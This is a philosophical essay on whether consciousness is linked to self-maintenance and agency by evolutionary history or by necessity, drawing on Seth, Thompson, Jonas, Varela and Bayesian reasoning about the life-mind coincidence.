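# Whether Agency and Consciousness Are Linked by Evolutionary History or by Necessity

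## What is being linked, and how strong a link can be

The only beings that nearly everyone agrees are conscious are living organisms, namely humans and, on most lists, at least some other animals. All of them keep themselves alive by feeding, breathing and repairing their tissues, and in ordinary health all of them act on their surroundings. Philosophers and biologists disagree about why consciousness occurs together with self-maintenance and action. Evolution may simply have produced experience in creatures that already maintained themselves and acted, in which case something could have experience without doing either. Or experience may depend by its nature on staying alive or on acting, in which case nothing that did neither could have experience.

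Agreement about which beings are conscious does not settle what consciousness requires. The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. The philosophers Pober and Schwitzgebel, in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, accept much the same list of conscious beings (people, presumably some animals, and no machine so far on good evidence) but conclude that consciousness can arise in materials very different from ours. They reason that the universe probably holds at least a thousand behaviourally sophisticated species, and that it would be odd if only those with our chemistry had experience. The two positions are closer than they look, because the species in Pober and Schwitzgebel's main argument are alive and Seth allows that life need not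 use carbon. Whether a conscious being must be made of a particular material is a separate question from whether it must keep itself going.

### Consciousness, self-maintenance and agency

Consciousness here means phenomenal consciousness, and "experience" means the same thing. Seth borrows his definition from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. Being a bat probably feels like something, in Seth's examples, and being a stone probably does not. An experience doesn't have to involve emotion, so looking at a grey wall is an experience, as is having a toothache. Intelligence is different because it concerns what a system can do. Thompson (2022), in *Could All Life Be Sentient?*, uses the narrower term "sentience" for the capacity to feel things as pleasant, unpleasant, or perhaps neutral.

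A bacterium in water that has more sugar on one side than on the other helps explain the other terms. As Thompson (2004) describes in *Life and mind*, the cell tumbles about until it happens to point in a direction in which the sugar increases, then swims forward by rotating its flagella, filaments that work together like a propeller. The cell tumbles again if the sugar starts to decrease. It has no map of the gradient, whose layout in space is visible only to an observer with a microscope. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) point out in *Defining Agency* that the cell has only a series of stronger and weaker readings over time to guide it.

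Self-maintenance is the activity by which a system keeps up the conditions it needs to continue existing. Cells do this all the time, in small ways. *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* (Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé, 2024) gives the example of the cell membrane, which has to stay between stiff and runny. When the membrane starts to harden, the cell builds in more unsaturated fatty acids, and when it gets too loose, the cell adds more saturated ones. A candle flame also maintains itself up to a point, since its heat melts the wax that feeds it, but it does not build its own parts.

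Autopoiesis, or self-production, is the stronger notion. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term in the 1970s for a network of processes that regenerates its own components and boundary. A bacterium's chemical reactions make its membrane, and the reactions would stop without the membrane to enclose them. Seth contrasts this with a car factory, which makes cars but does not make itself.

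Self-production alone does not make a system act. Thompson describes artificial chemical systems with membranes that catalyse their own production. These meet Maturana and Varela's definition, yet they have no metabolism and show no directed behaviour. Later theorists therefore added adaptivity, the requirement that a living system also register whether it is nearing the limit beyond which it falls apart, and adjust.

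Minimal agency comes with adaptivity, and it means regulating one's exchange with the surroundings by a norm of one's own, such as staying alive. Barandiaran and colleagues set three conditions for it. An agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings as an individual, without relying on an observer to do so. It must be an active source of its interactions with its environment. And it must regulate that activity by its own norm, so that it can succeed or fail. Their test cases show what the conditions exclude. Osmosis through a membrane may benefit a cell, but the cell does not bring it about. A Parkinson's tremor comes from the patient but is not regulated by any of the patient's norms. A kitten gets the warmth it needs through its mother's actions, not its own. The swimming bacterium meets all three conditions.

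Being an "active source" is the hardest of these to pin down, because physical influence between a system and its surroundings runs both ways. Barandiaran and colleagues write it like this:

```
dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)
dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)
Δp = H_T(S),  where p belongs to Q
```

S is the state of the agent and E the state of the environment. Each changes in a way that depends on both, under a set of conditions Q. The last line introduces an asymmetry, because over some period T the agent's own state alters some of those conditions, p. In the bacterium, p could be how often the flagella change their direction of rotation. The paper compares someone who dives off a cliff with someone who slips off it. Gravity causes most of the motion in both cases, and the two fall in almost exactly the same way, but the diver's muscles set up the fall. Barandiaran and colleagues concede that their account of this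 condition is incomplete.

Pacherie (2026) observes in *Agency* that philosophers tend to take human intentional action as their model, which makes simpler forms of agency hard to describe in positive terms. Someone who walks to the kitchen for sugar has an aim in mind and could drop it. Minimal agency requires no thought or intention, so finding it in a bacterium is no evidence that the bacterium has plans. Rosslenbroich and colleagues use the word more broadly still. They count metabolism itself as agency and so say that there is no life without it, but on their usage this is true by definition. The narrower usage is more helpful here because it leaves open whether a given living thing is an agent.

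### Four links

"Life and mind go together" can mean at least four things, and each raises the questions of whether one thing is needed for the other and whether it is enough. Oxygen, for example, is needed for a fire but is not enough to start one, while a lit match in dry straw is enough but not needed, since lightning could also start the fire.

Self-production alone is not enough for agency, as the artificial membranes show. According to Barandiaran and colleagues, it is enough when combined with adaptive regulation of the exchange with the environment. Their definition also requires self-maintenance in a general sense, because an agent's regulation must help sustain some of the processes that make it up. It does not require metabolism, and allows for agents whose self-sustaining processes are patterns of brain activity or even social habits.

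The link between self-maintenance and prediction is less obvious. Maturana argued in 1970 that a living system's circular organisation implies a prediction that the kinds of interaction that happened before will happen again. The bacterium's machinery, for example, works only if sugar remains usable as food. If the prediction fails, the cell disintegrates. In this thin sense, self-maintenance is enough for prediction, although Thompson reports that later theorists in the same tradition reject Maturana's assumption that organisms keep returning to the same states. Self-maintenance is not needed for every kind of prediction, since a computer can forecast the weather without doing anything to produce itself.

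Few people would take the forecasting computer's output as a sign that it feels anything, so prediction alone does not seem to be enough for consciousness. The question of whether experience needs prediction arises because of predictive processing, a family of theories on which the brain perceives and acts by predicting its sensory input and reducing the error in those predictions. Even if one of these theories is true of people, it would not follow that all experience must work that way.

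The remaining link is between agency and consciousness. Thompson asks why there could not be agents that respond to what is good or bad for them but feel nothing, and he thinks those who attribute feeling to every cell have not answered this question. In the other direction, *How agency is constitutive of phenomenal consciousness* (2024) argues that experience requires agency. This claim is about the overall state of being conscious, so it does not require anyone to control each passing sensation.

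These links are easy to combine wrongly. If being alive is enough for agency, and consciousness needs agency, it does not follow that consciousness needs life, because something that is not alive might also be an agent. The conclusion would follow if consciousness needed agency and agency needed life, but it would be no stronger than the weaker of those two links.

### Companions, causes and parts

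People wear scarves and gloves on the same days because cold weather prompts them to wear both. The two are correlated, but neither causes the other. Knitting needles are part of a scarf's causal origin, but the scarf survives if its owner throws them away. The link between yarn and a scarf is constitution, since there is no scarf without the yarn. Constitution means that one thing is part of what the other is, or of what any instance of the other requires.

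Constitutive claims carry some kind of necessity, and philosophers distinguish several grades. "Bachelors are unmarried men", an example from PhilPapers' *Nomological Necessity*, is conceptually necessary. It is true because of what the words mean, and denying it is incoherent. "Water is H2O" is metaphysically necessary. Chemists had to discover it, so someone could understand the word "water" and still deny it, but since it is true, nothing could be water without being H2O. Natural necessity is weaker. Copper expands when heated because of the laws of nature, and under different laws it might not.

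The middle of this scale is more contentious than its ends. The encyclopedia entry *Modality, Philosophy and Metaphysics of* introduces metaphysical necessity as a somewhat more controversial grade between logical and natural necessity. Natural necessity is also disputed, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* discusses whether the laws of nature have a special necessity of their own.

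"It swims towards the sugar and feels nothing" is a coherent description of a bacterium, so its behaviour does not conceptually entail feeling, and Thompson agrees that he can see no such entailment. But coherence does not establish metaphysical possibility, since "water is not H2O" is coherent too. Mallozzi, Vaidya and Wallner, writing on how people come to know what is possible, treat the step from conceptual to metaphysical modality as a separate problem, part of what they call the navigation question. So even though an unfeeling bacterium or machine is easy to describe, the link between agency and consciousness could still be metaphysically necessary. If it is not, the laws of nature might still link them. Seth distinguishes grades of necessity in the same way when he discusses intelligence and consciousness. He thinks it plausible that they are independent both logically and under the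 laws of nature, although they do not seem to be independent in the creatures that actually exist.

*How agency is constitutive of phenomenal consciousness* distinguishes two kinds of constitution. In conceptual constitution, one concept contains the other, as the concept of an action contains that of an agent making an effort. In instantial constitution, neither concept contains the other, but no instance of one can occur without the other. The standard example is colour and extension. One can think about red without thinking about size, but every red patch has some size. Sunrise and waking up are not linked in either way, since people sleep through sunrises.

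The relation runs in only one direction. Colour needs extension, but a volume of clear air takes up space and has no colour. The paper's thesis is that agency stands to experience as extension stands to colour: every experience needs agency, though the concept of experience does not contain it. This is a bold claim, and the comparison with colour makes it look a little more plausible than it is. Hardly anyone can picture a red patch of no size, but it is at least easy to describe a stream of sensation in a creature that does nothing at all. The claim about agency therefore needs an argument, even though the claim about colour is convincing without one.

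### Where it came from and what it is

Explaining what caused consciousness to arise is different from explaining what any instance of it requires. Either question can be fully answered without answering the other, just as someone could know exactly how a scarf was knitted without knowing whether the yarn was wool. Still, origins can be evidence. If we learn that the scarf was made for an Arctic expedition, we have good reason to think it is wool. Sometimes a thing's origin is even part of what it is. For example, a perfect copy of a banknote is a forgery because of who printed it.

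Writers on consciousness differ in how readily they infer a necessary link from an evolutionary one. *Consciousness as a Biological Phenomenon* treats consciousness as an adaptation for dealing with the problems of living, and concludes on that basis that most non-living things, though not all, cannot be conscious. That conclusion needs the further premise that something that evolved for a function cannot exist without that function. Seth is more cautious. He suggests that the need to stay alive, by regulating the body in anticipation of trouble, may have driven the evolution of the predictive mechanisms behind conscious perception. If features of being alive then turn out to explain, predict and control features of being conscious, he writes, a necessary relation between them becomes more plausible. His caution seems right, because the explanation might still hold only for the kind of experience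 that animals have.

The main positions differ over which link is necessary and how strong it is. According to the history-versus-necessity argument, evolution would have made experience and self-maintenance coincide whether or not one needs the other, so their coincidence does not show a necessary link. Biopsychists hold that all living systems are conscious, including bacteria. Other philosophers hold that experience requires an agent. Biological naturalists believe that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them, and some of these naturalists expect science to discover why this must be so. Another view is that a state's evolutionary history is part of what makes it conscious. Computational functionalists deny that consciousness requires life, because they think the right computation is enough, whatever carries it out.

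## The argument that shared history does not show a necessary link

Many people suspect that consciousness needs life because every conscious being they know of is alive. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, put it bluntly: humanity knows of "exactly one type of thing in the universe that produces consciousness", and things of that type are wet, metabolising and carbon-based. If the history-versus-necessity argument is right, this observation is much weaker evidence than it seems. The argument goes like this:

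1. Every being known to be conscious evolved.
2. Natural selection keeps only lineages whose members maintain themselves, at least until they reproduce.
3. So any trait that evolves will turn up in self-maintaining beings, whether or not it depends on self-maintenance.
4. So all known conscious beings would maintain themselves even if consciousness did not require it.
5. Therefore the fact that they all do cannot tell us whether consciousness depends on self-maintenance or only shares a history with it.

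Step 2 is slightly too strong. Viruses evolve by natural selection, although they have no metabolism and rely on the cells they infect to copy them. But a virus also has no nervous system, or anything else that most theories connect with experience, so we cannot attribute its presumed lack of experience to its lack of self-maintenance in particular. Anything with a brain needs time to grow it and has to stay alive in the meantime.

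The same reasoning applies to minimal agency. An animal that never regulated its exchange with its surroundings would soon starve, so experience would have evolved in agents even if it did not require agency.

All organisms maintain themselves, so none of them can show what happens to consciousness without self-maintenance. Comparing organisms with one another, or the same organism at different times, can only show that self-maintenance is not enough for consciousness. The blog post *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* quotes the philosopher Matthias Michel, who points out that people keep breathing under general anaesthesia, and that biology is full of other unconscious processes, such as digestion and the fight against infection. Michel thinks this gives some reason not to link consciousness to self-production at all. That goes too far if the claim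 is that consciousness requires self-production, because a requirement can be present without the thing that depends on it, as oxygen can be present without fire.

Death cannot show whether consciousness depends on self-maintenance. The two stop together, but the heart also stops supplying the brain, so the neurons stop firing and any computation they were carrying out ends. Someone who thinks that consciousness depends on computation alone therefore expects a corpse to be unconscious just as firmly as someone who thinks it depends on life.

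Biological features narrower than self-maintenance are easier to test, because some animals lack them. Chandaria and colleagues describe an example from the philosopher Ned Block. Comb jellies may have been the first animals, and at one stage of their lives they have an electrical nervous system, with chemical synapses only where it meets the environment. Later animals developed nervous systems in which neurons communicate by releasing chemicals, and all the strong candidates for consciousness are among these later animals. Comb jellies differ from octopuses and people in many other ways, so this comparison is weak evidence that the chemistry matters, but no similar comparison is possible for self-maintenance, because no group of organisms lacks it.

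### How much the coincidence is worth

Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis given some evidence, can put rough numbers on the argument. Let N be the hypothesis that consciousness needs self-maintenance, and C the fact that every being known to be conscious maintains itself.

```
P(N | C) = P(N) × P(C | N) / [P(N) × P(C | N) + P(not N) × P(C | not N)]
```

Suppose that someone gives N a probability of 0.3 before considering the coincidence. If N is true, the coincidence was bound to occur, so P(C | N) is 1. If N is false, evolution would still have made the coincidence very likely, say 0.95. Then:

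```
P(N | C) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 0.31
```

The coincidence has moved them from 0.30 to 0.31, which is hardly worth mentioning. But if the coincidence would have had a probability of only 0.1 without a necessary link, the result is very different:

```
P(N | C) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.81
```

A figure near 0.95 is reasonable if evolution is the only process that has had a serious chance of producing conscious beings. The remaining 0.05 is the chance that something conscious would have arisen another way by now and that people would have recognised it.

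The way people decide what is conscious pushes the figure up further. They start with themselves and then include creatures that resemble them, so they would have trouble recognizing a conscious thing that did not maintain itself. Hansen gives a reason for being strict about this in a commentary on the philosopher Jonathan Birch. Researchers identified the markers of sentience in living systems, where some of the markers contribute to self-maintenance, and it is unclear whether they are as reliable in an artificial system that does not maintain itself. This caution is sensible, but the less willing people are to count a non-living thing as conscious, the less their never having done so supports a necessary link.

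Justifying 0.1 would require many things that do not maintain themselves but would probably be conscious if self-maintenance were unnecessary, and a reliable way of telling that they are not conscious. For example, 0.1 would be fair if engineers had built hundreds of machines with every kind of organisation that theories of consciousness require, and a trustworthy test had found no experience in any of them.

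Nobody has done anything like this. Existing AI systems come closest. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (Klatzmann and Doerig, 2026) reports that scientists broadly agree that current systems are not conscious, but agree far less about why. The systems may lack self-maintenance or the right computation. Their example may justify a figure somewhat below 0.95, but with a starting probability of 0.3 for the necessary link, the figure has to fall below about 0.43 before that link becomes more likely than not.

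The number of conscious species does not strengthen the case for N, because the history of life predicts the results for all of them at once. If a hundred conscious species were independent tests, each with a 0.95 chance of maintaining itself without a necessary link, the chance that all of them would do so would be about 0.006, and the probability of N would rise to almost 0.99. But the remaining 5 per cent reflects doubt about whether something conscious would have turned up outside evolution, and observing another evolved species does not reduce that doubt.

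Klatzmann and Doerig point out that all known conscious systems also live on Earth, which does not show that only Earth can support consciousness. This comparison is fair to the evidence but slightly unfair to the hypothesis that consciousness depends on staying alive. Few people would have given a probability as high as 0.3 to the idea that consciousness depends on being on Earth, and astronauts have stayed conscious on the way to the Moon. The hypothesis about staying alive may have other support, but that belongs in the starting probability of 0.3, so the calculation does not address it.

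### Light detection, digestion and healing

Eyes evolved in living things, but cameras register images without being alive. Before photography, someone might have supposed that only a living thing could register an image. Something is a light detector if it responds to light in the right way, and silicon can do that as well as a retina. The parallel covers only detecting light, since whether anything could have visual experience without being alive is the question at issue. Klatzmann and Doerig give the example of adding whole numbers, which relies on biological features in a brain but not in a calculator.

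Digestion has the same kind of history, but it is harder to reproduce in a machine. Chandaria and colleagues cite the philosopher John Searle, who held that consciousness is a biological feature of the brain, just as digestion is a feature of the stomach. A computer simulation of the stomach's chemistry does not digest anything, because breaking down food takes actual acids and enzymes.

Two traits can share an evolutionary history and differ completely in what they require, so the history-versus-necessity argument removes one piece of support for a necessary link without showing that there is no such link. The argument does not show that consciousness could exist without life, just as the fact that consciousness and life have occurred together does not show that it could not. Settling the question requires knowing which kind of trait consciousness is.

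Digestion is an imperfect parallel for defenders of self-maintenance, though, because a beaker of the right enzymes can break down starch without being alive. If consciousness resembled digestion, it would need a certain chemistry, but perhaps not a system that keeps itself going. Healing is a closer parallel because it is something an organism does to itself. A tailor can mend a torn coat so well that the tear disappears, but the coat has not healed. Unlike the concept of healing, the concept of experience does not obviously include self-maintenance, so if experience does require it, someone will have to discover that or argue for it.

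Computational functionalists think that consciousness is more like addition, in that the right computation is enough for it. "The right computation" includes how the processing is organised as well as its outputs, so a machine that gave all of a person's answers by a quite different method might not qualify. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* recommends adding that the right computation is also necessary, since otherwise the view could be true even if nearly all conscious beings owed their consciousness to something else. The post also notes that only about a third of the philosophers who responded to the 2020 PhilPapers survey accepted any kind of functionalism.

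Chandaria and colleagues discuss what they call organismic functionalism, the family of theories on which consciousness requires organism-like functions such as self-maintenance and the regulation of the body. They say the central challenge for these theories is whether the functions are necessary for consciousness or only describe the path it happened to take in biological evolution. A computational functionalist takes the second view, on which self-maintenance and metabolism are features of human and animal consciousness but not of consciousness as such. A system with the right organisation could then be conscious even if it had no stake in its own survival.

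Organismic theorists reply, in an argument Chandaria and colleagues also set out, that experience involves things mattering to the one who has it. Nothing matters to a system that has no precarious existence to maintain, so there is nothing it is like to be that system. Because this is a claim about what experience is, the history-versus-necessity argument does not count against it. But the claim that things can matter only to a system that has to maintain its own existence needs more support than it gets. People care about plenty of things that make no difference to their survival, such as how a novel ends, and it is not obvious why a being would have to keep itself alive to care in that way.

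Computational functionalists can't rely on correlation alone either. All the agreed cases of consciousness involve nervous systems that process information, but evolution would explain this too, since animals that process information well tend to survive. Chandaria and colleagues report a similar point from Block, that in people certain functional roles occur together with the biological mechanisms that carry them out, and nobody knows whether consciousness depends on the roles, the mechanisms or both. Klatzmann and Doerig add that computational functionalism and the biological view could both be true, if only living systems can carry out the relevant computation, and that both could be false. Evidence against one is therefore not necessarily evidence for the other.

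One argument for functionalism that doesn't rely on coincidence is a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one by one with silicon parts that respond to every input exactly as the originals did. The example stipulates that the person's behaviour stays the same. If silicon could not support experience, the person's experience would have to disappear, either gradually or all at once. The philosopher David Chalmers, who developed the best-known version, finds this hard to believe, because at some stage the person would attend closely to a badly faded experience and notice nothing wrong. Seth replies that if consciousness depends on what the brain is made of, the replacement would affect it.

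Even if Chalmers is right, the person with the silicon brain still has lungs, a liver and a stomach, and still has to eat. The experiment would show that experience does not need living neurons, but its subject remains a self-maintaining organism throughout. To reach a conscious being that does not maintain itself, the surgeons would also have to replace the rest of the body with parts that do not maintain themselves, and someone who thinks consciousness requires self-maintenance could deny that experience would survive that step.

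### Whether evolution can justify claims about consciousness

Some researchers hope that the details of how consciousness evolved can reveal more about its link to agency than the bare fact that the two occur together. *On the Evolution, Science, and Metaphysics of Consciousness* (Veit, 2025) defends one of the most developed accounts of this kind. It starts from what Veit calls pathological complexity, roughly the difficulty of trading off competing actions over a lifetime. An animal might have to choose between fighting an infection and saving energy, or between eating and staying safe. This difficulty grew sharply in the Cambrian explosion, when many new kinds of animal appeared between about 540 and 520 million years ago. Veit proposes that feelings of good and bad evolved as a common scale for comparing the options in such choices.

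In *How to Live in the Moment*, De Weerd and Dung (2025) use Veit's account to argue that evolution cannot be the foundation for claims about consciousness. They distinguish between coming up with a hypothesis and justifying it. Evolutionary thinking may be an excellent source of hypotheses, but the main evidence for or against them has to come from people and other animals alive today.

De Weerd and Dung's central objection is that, even if Cambrian animals needed a common currency, the evidence shows at most that evolution favoured valence, the marking of options as better or worse. A brain might do that unconsciously, and nothing in the fossil record shows what feeling would add. They report that Veit accepts that unconscious means could have solved the problem, but thinks that conscious feeling did so more efficiently. They reply that he has given no evidence that it was more efficient.

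Evolutionary stories are also easy to produce. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey has suggested that consciousness helps creatures understand their own minds and so predict the behaviour of others. That would make self-consciousness the basic kind, whereas Veit thinks feelings of good and bad are basic. Both stories sound plausible. De Weerd and Dung think that we can choose between them only if we already know what consciousness does, and that we have to learn this from experiments, such as comparing what people can do with stimuli they see consciously and with stimuli they process without awareness. We need the same knowledge to interpret fossils and ancient tools.

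Veit replies that this is a caricature. He argues that a Darwinian account of the eye can use experiments on human eyes, so an evolutionary account of consciousness should be able to use evidence from people too. Evolution adds further constraints, because a proposal about what consciousness is for should fit what is known about how ancient animals lived. He also worries that researchers who start from humans will mistake features peculiar to human experience for features of all experience.

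Veit is right that evolutionary evidence has some value, and de Weerd and Dung do not deny it. They list several supporting uses for it, including comparing species in which consciousness arose separately. The disagreement is mostly about which evidence comes first. It has limited bearing on the question of necessity, because even if Veit were entirely right, that would show what consciousness evolved to do but not what it requires.

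### Consciousness as a by-product

The history-versus-necessity argument assumes that consciousness evolved, but not that it evolved because it was useful. Robinson, Maley and Piccinini (2015), in *Is Consciousness a Spandrel?*, explore the possibility that it did not. Spandrels are the curved spaces that builders cannot avoid leaving between the arches under a dome. Artists have painted some of them so beautifully that they look like the purpose of the design. The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin borrowed the word for traits that are by-products of useful traits. Consciousness may be a by-product of complex brains, which help animals survive. Or it may have spread by chance, as some eye colours are thought to have done.

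Robinson and colleagues start from the fact that natural selection works on what organisms do. If a conscious animal and an unconscious one foraged in the same way and used the same resources, selection would favor neither. So anyone who thinks consciousness evolved because it was useful has to say what it allows an animal to do. The strong answer is that some mental tasks are impossible without it. The weak answer is that creatures like us need it for those tasks, but other creatures might not. Similarly, life on Earth needs DNA to reproduce, but life elsewhere might use something else. If the weak answer is right, consciousness has a biological function but no necessary link to the tasks it helps us do.

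A by-product can be necessary or accidental. Robinson and colleagues illustrate the difference with an imaginary species whose horns are useful but, being white, attract predators. If horns could be another colour, selection should eventually get rid of the white ones, but if they can only grow from white material, the whiteness will last as long as the horns are worth having. Consciousness might be like the second case. They suggest that, by natural law, any large enough number of tightly connected processing units may give rise to it.

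If consciousness were an unavoidable by-product of complexity, it would be necessarily linked to complexity, not to self-maintenance. A complex enough machine would be conscious whether or not it kept itself going. So showing that consciousness has no function would not show that it lacks necessary conditions.

Veit objects that something with no benefit would have disappeared, particularly since the brain structures behind consciousness use a lot of resources. Snakes, for example, lost their legs when legs no longer helped them. But this objection overlooks that consciousness could be like the white horns. If it comes automatically with a useful brain, selection can't remove consciousness and keep the brain. And if consciousness requires no resources beyond those the brain already uses, selection wouldn't favor removing it.

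However, the positive case for the by-product view is weak. One of Robinson and colleagues' criteria for a by-product is that nobody has a good account of the trait's value or of how selection could have produced it, but that may only reflect how little anyone knows. They mention that biologists long considered the backward wiring of the vertebrate retina an unfortunate accident, then discovered that it helps certain light-sensitive cells get the light they need.

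Robinson and colleagues also discuss some evidence against their own hypothesis. During complex partial seizures, people who seem to have lost consciousness may go on driving or playing the piano, but only in a highly automatic way, and they appear unable to form new plans. This may be because planning needs consciousness, but Robinson and colleagues point out that the seizure might instead disrupt planning and consciousness separately.

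### When the fit is close

The best reply to the history-versus-necessity argument is that the evidence shows more than a coincidence. Hunger grows as the body runs short of food, and breathlessness comes on as carbon dioxide builds up in the blood. Both feel bad, and both push the sufferer to do something about the problem. Seth argues that such feelings are how the brain perceives and controls the state of the body, and he thinks a match this detailed would make a necessary link more plausible.

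After the coincidence, the probability of a necessary link was 0.31. If a close fit has a probability of 0.8 when consciousness needs self-maintenance and 0.4 when it does not, the same arithmetic shows that finding a close fit raises the probability of a necessary link to about 0.47, a much bigger change than the coincidence produced.

But 0.4 may be too low. If feelings influence behaviour, selection would fit them to the body's needs whether or not feeling required a body. Animals that enjoyed suffocating, for example, would have been less likely to survive and reproduce. With 0.7 instead, the probability rises only to about 0.34. The fit between feelings and bodily needs shows that selection matched them, but it doesn't follow that there could be no feeling without a body.

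The match between how things feel and whether they are good or bad for an animal counts more heavily against the version of the by-product view on which consciousness has no effects at all. Selection could not have adjusted feelings that did not affect behaviour, so it would be rather lucky that burns hurt and that eating when hungry is pleasant. Robinson and colleagues need not accept that version, since a by-product can have effects that selection never favoured.

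The fit between experience and bodily regulation supports necessity only if it goes beyond what selection would have produced anyway. Hunger is a poor test because selection would have tied it to the body's needs. Looking at a grey wall would be a better test because it has no obvious bearing on those needs. If the details of that experience also turned out to depend on how the brain regulates the body, shared history would be a less satisfying explanation.

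Reichert (2025), in *Is biology necessary for consciousness?*, doubts that even this would be enough. Reichert, who has worked in computational neuroscience, accepts that having a body and staying alive probably matter a great deal to what human experience is like, but he asks why it should follow that there can be no experience without them. A machine might never see as he does but still see in its own way. He also asks why it should matter to consciousness that animals are made of cells that regenerate, and the fit between hunger and food does not explain why it should.

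Klatzmann and Doerig say that a theory should name a biological feature and predict how consciousness changes when that feature changes, and that experimenters should then test the prediction. Defenders of the biological view must also show that the feature is unique to living things. Experimenters can partly test bodily regulation in this way, for example by altering a volunteer's heart rate and asking whether anything looks or feels different. These experiments change how the body maintains itself, but because the volunteer stays alive throughout, they don't test what happens to consciousness without self-maintenance.

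## The case that living already involves feeling

Some philosophers and biologists connect experience with life on the basis of what it is to be alive, rather than the fact that the two occur together. A living thing has to keep itself going, so things can go well or badly for it, and they argue that any such being already feels. If they are right, bacteria felt something long before there were animals.

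The zoologist Ernst Haeckel named this position biopsychism in 1892. Thompson's *Could All Life Be Sentient?* explains that Haeckel placed it between panpsychism, the view that all matter feels, and zoopsychism, which reserves real mental life for the higher animals. Haeckel himself preferred panpsychism. Thompson takes biopsychism to mean that being alive is enough for feeling. He sets aside the further claim that only living things feel, because he would then have to decide whether a robot could. Proving biopsychism in his sense would therefore not settle whether experience needs life. The tradition behind biopsychism does offer a reason to think that it does, which is that nothing can matter to a being that does not need to keep itself in existence.

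### Jonas on metabolism

Hans Jonas, a former student of Martin Heidegger, thought that philosophers had overlooked how strange it is that organisms stay the same while their matter changes. In letters to his wife, published as *Didactic Letters to Lore Jonas, 1944*, he compares an organism with a particle. The particle remains the same particle because it follows an unbroken path through space and time, which it does nothing to bring about. An organism such as a mouse survives only by constantly taking in new matter, rebuilding its form from it, and getting rid of the old.

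Jonas later called this condition "needful freedom". Di Paolo explains in *"The Phenomenon of Life", by Hans Jonas* that an organism is free of any particular collection of particles but always needs some. Marcos (2023), in *The Concept of Organism in the Philosophy of Hans Jonas*, criticises the use of "freedom" here, and it is a strong word for a bacterium, which can't choose whether to feed. But Jonas's argument doesn't depend on the word. An organism's activity keeps it in existence, and Jonas concluded that every organism is concerned with its own continuation. The goal of this activity is to continue. Hverven and Netland (2021) point out in *Projection or encounter?* that if the goal were the state in which the process ends, the purpose of life would be death.

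Jonas then moves from concern to feeling without giving an argument. In the letters, he writes that when a single-celled creature bumps into something, the contact affects it as a sensation in which it also feels itself. In his 1966 book *The Phenomenon of Life*, he states the connection as a principle: "there is no teleology without inwardness". Teleology is being directed at a goal, and inwardness is having an inner life, however dim.

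### From self-production to sense-making

Maturana and Varela, the biologists who introduced autopoiesis, originally called living systems "purposeless", since one can describe a network that produces its own parts and boundary without mentioning what any of it is for. Varela changed his mind near the end of his life. In *Life and mind*, Thompson recounts pressing him about purposes by email. In June 1999 Varela was "still quite suspicious" of them, but by December he thought that a full teleology came back, as something intrinsic to life in action. Thompson wonders whether Varela's long illness, which included a liver transplant, contributed to the change. The illness may explain why he changed his mind, but it is no reason to think the later view is correct.

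*Life after Kant* (Weber and Varela, 2002) presents the later view, combining autopoiesis with Jonas's ideas. Weber and Varela argue that a system that produces itself thereby affirms its own existence, and that its surroundings acquire meaning in relation to that. Varela called this sense-making. Sucrose, for instance, is a real molecule with a definite structure, but it is food only for something whose metabolism can use it. Sense-making became a central idea of enactivism, which holds that a mind is something an organism brings about by acting in its surroundings, not a set of inner pictures of them.

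Petrol is fuel only in relation to an engine, but an engine doesn't engage in sense-making, so sense-making must involve more than being useful to something. Enactivists add precariousness. The processes that make up a bacterium depend on one another and run down if the network that sustains them stops, whereas a car with an empty tank can sit in a garage for years and still be a car.

A system with only precarious self-production either continues or falls apart, so it could produce itself without treating anything as better or worse. Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, therefore added adaptivity, the requirement that the system also respond to danger before it falls apart. Barandiaran and Moreno argue that metabolism may be enough to ground norms, but that adaptivity also needs a regulatory subsystem partly decoupled from the rest of the organism. Candle flames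 and tornadoes also sustain themselves for a while, but as Hverven and Netland report, nothing so far suggests that they can regulate their exchange with the environment in this way.

### Where feeling enters the argument

Put together, these ideas give an argument from staying alive to feeling:

1. A precarious system has to act in order to go on existing.
2. Its continued existence therefore sets a norm, which its activity can meet or fail to meet.
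3. By that norm, some things are good for the system and others are bad for it.
4. A system for which things are good or bad has a point of view.
5. A point of view is felt.

The idea that an organism sets its own norm is controversial. The philosophers Mario Villalobos and Dave Ward object that science has shown there are no purposes in nature outside human life, so anyone who finds them in a cell is projecting. Hverven and Netland answer on Jonas's behalf that modern science excluded purposes as a matter of method, rather than discovering that there are none. Its failure to find them would then leave the question open, just as searching a beach with a metal detector leaves open whether there is wood on it. Jonas adds that people who argue against purposes are trying to convince somebody, and so have a purpose themselves. This is a good reason to believe that humans have purposes, but not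 that bacteria do.

Survival is also an odd choice for the only norm. A Pacific salmon swims upriver, spawns and dies, so the journey fails by the standard of its own survival. Marcos criticises Jonas for leaving out reproduction, and Di Paolo asks whether values such as sex and the care of offspring derive from metabolism. The answer affects whether experience needs life. Jonas held that a goal-seeking machine has no purposes of its own, because reaching its goals doesn't help keep it in existence. But if animals can have values that don't come from staying alive, perhaps something that doesn't have to stay alive could have values too. Di Paolo leaves this open.

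Even if we grant the first three steps, the argument switches between two meanings of "point of view." Weber and Varela observe that only a small part of what happens around an organism makes any difference to it, and that the organism sorts this part into things to approach and things to avoid. A bacterium has a point of view in this sense. In the other sense, having a point of view means that things seem some way to someone. Steps 1 to 3 support only the first sense, but step 5 is plausible only in the second. Words like "concern" and "interest" make the switch easy to miss because they ordinarily suggest feeling. But as Thompson explains, Jonas's "concern" is a way of existing, not a mental state, so a bacterium could have it and feel nothing.

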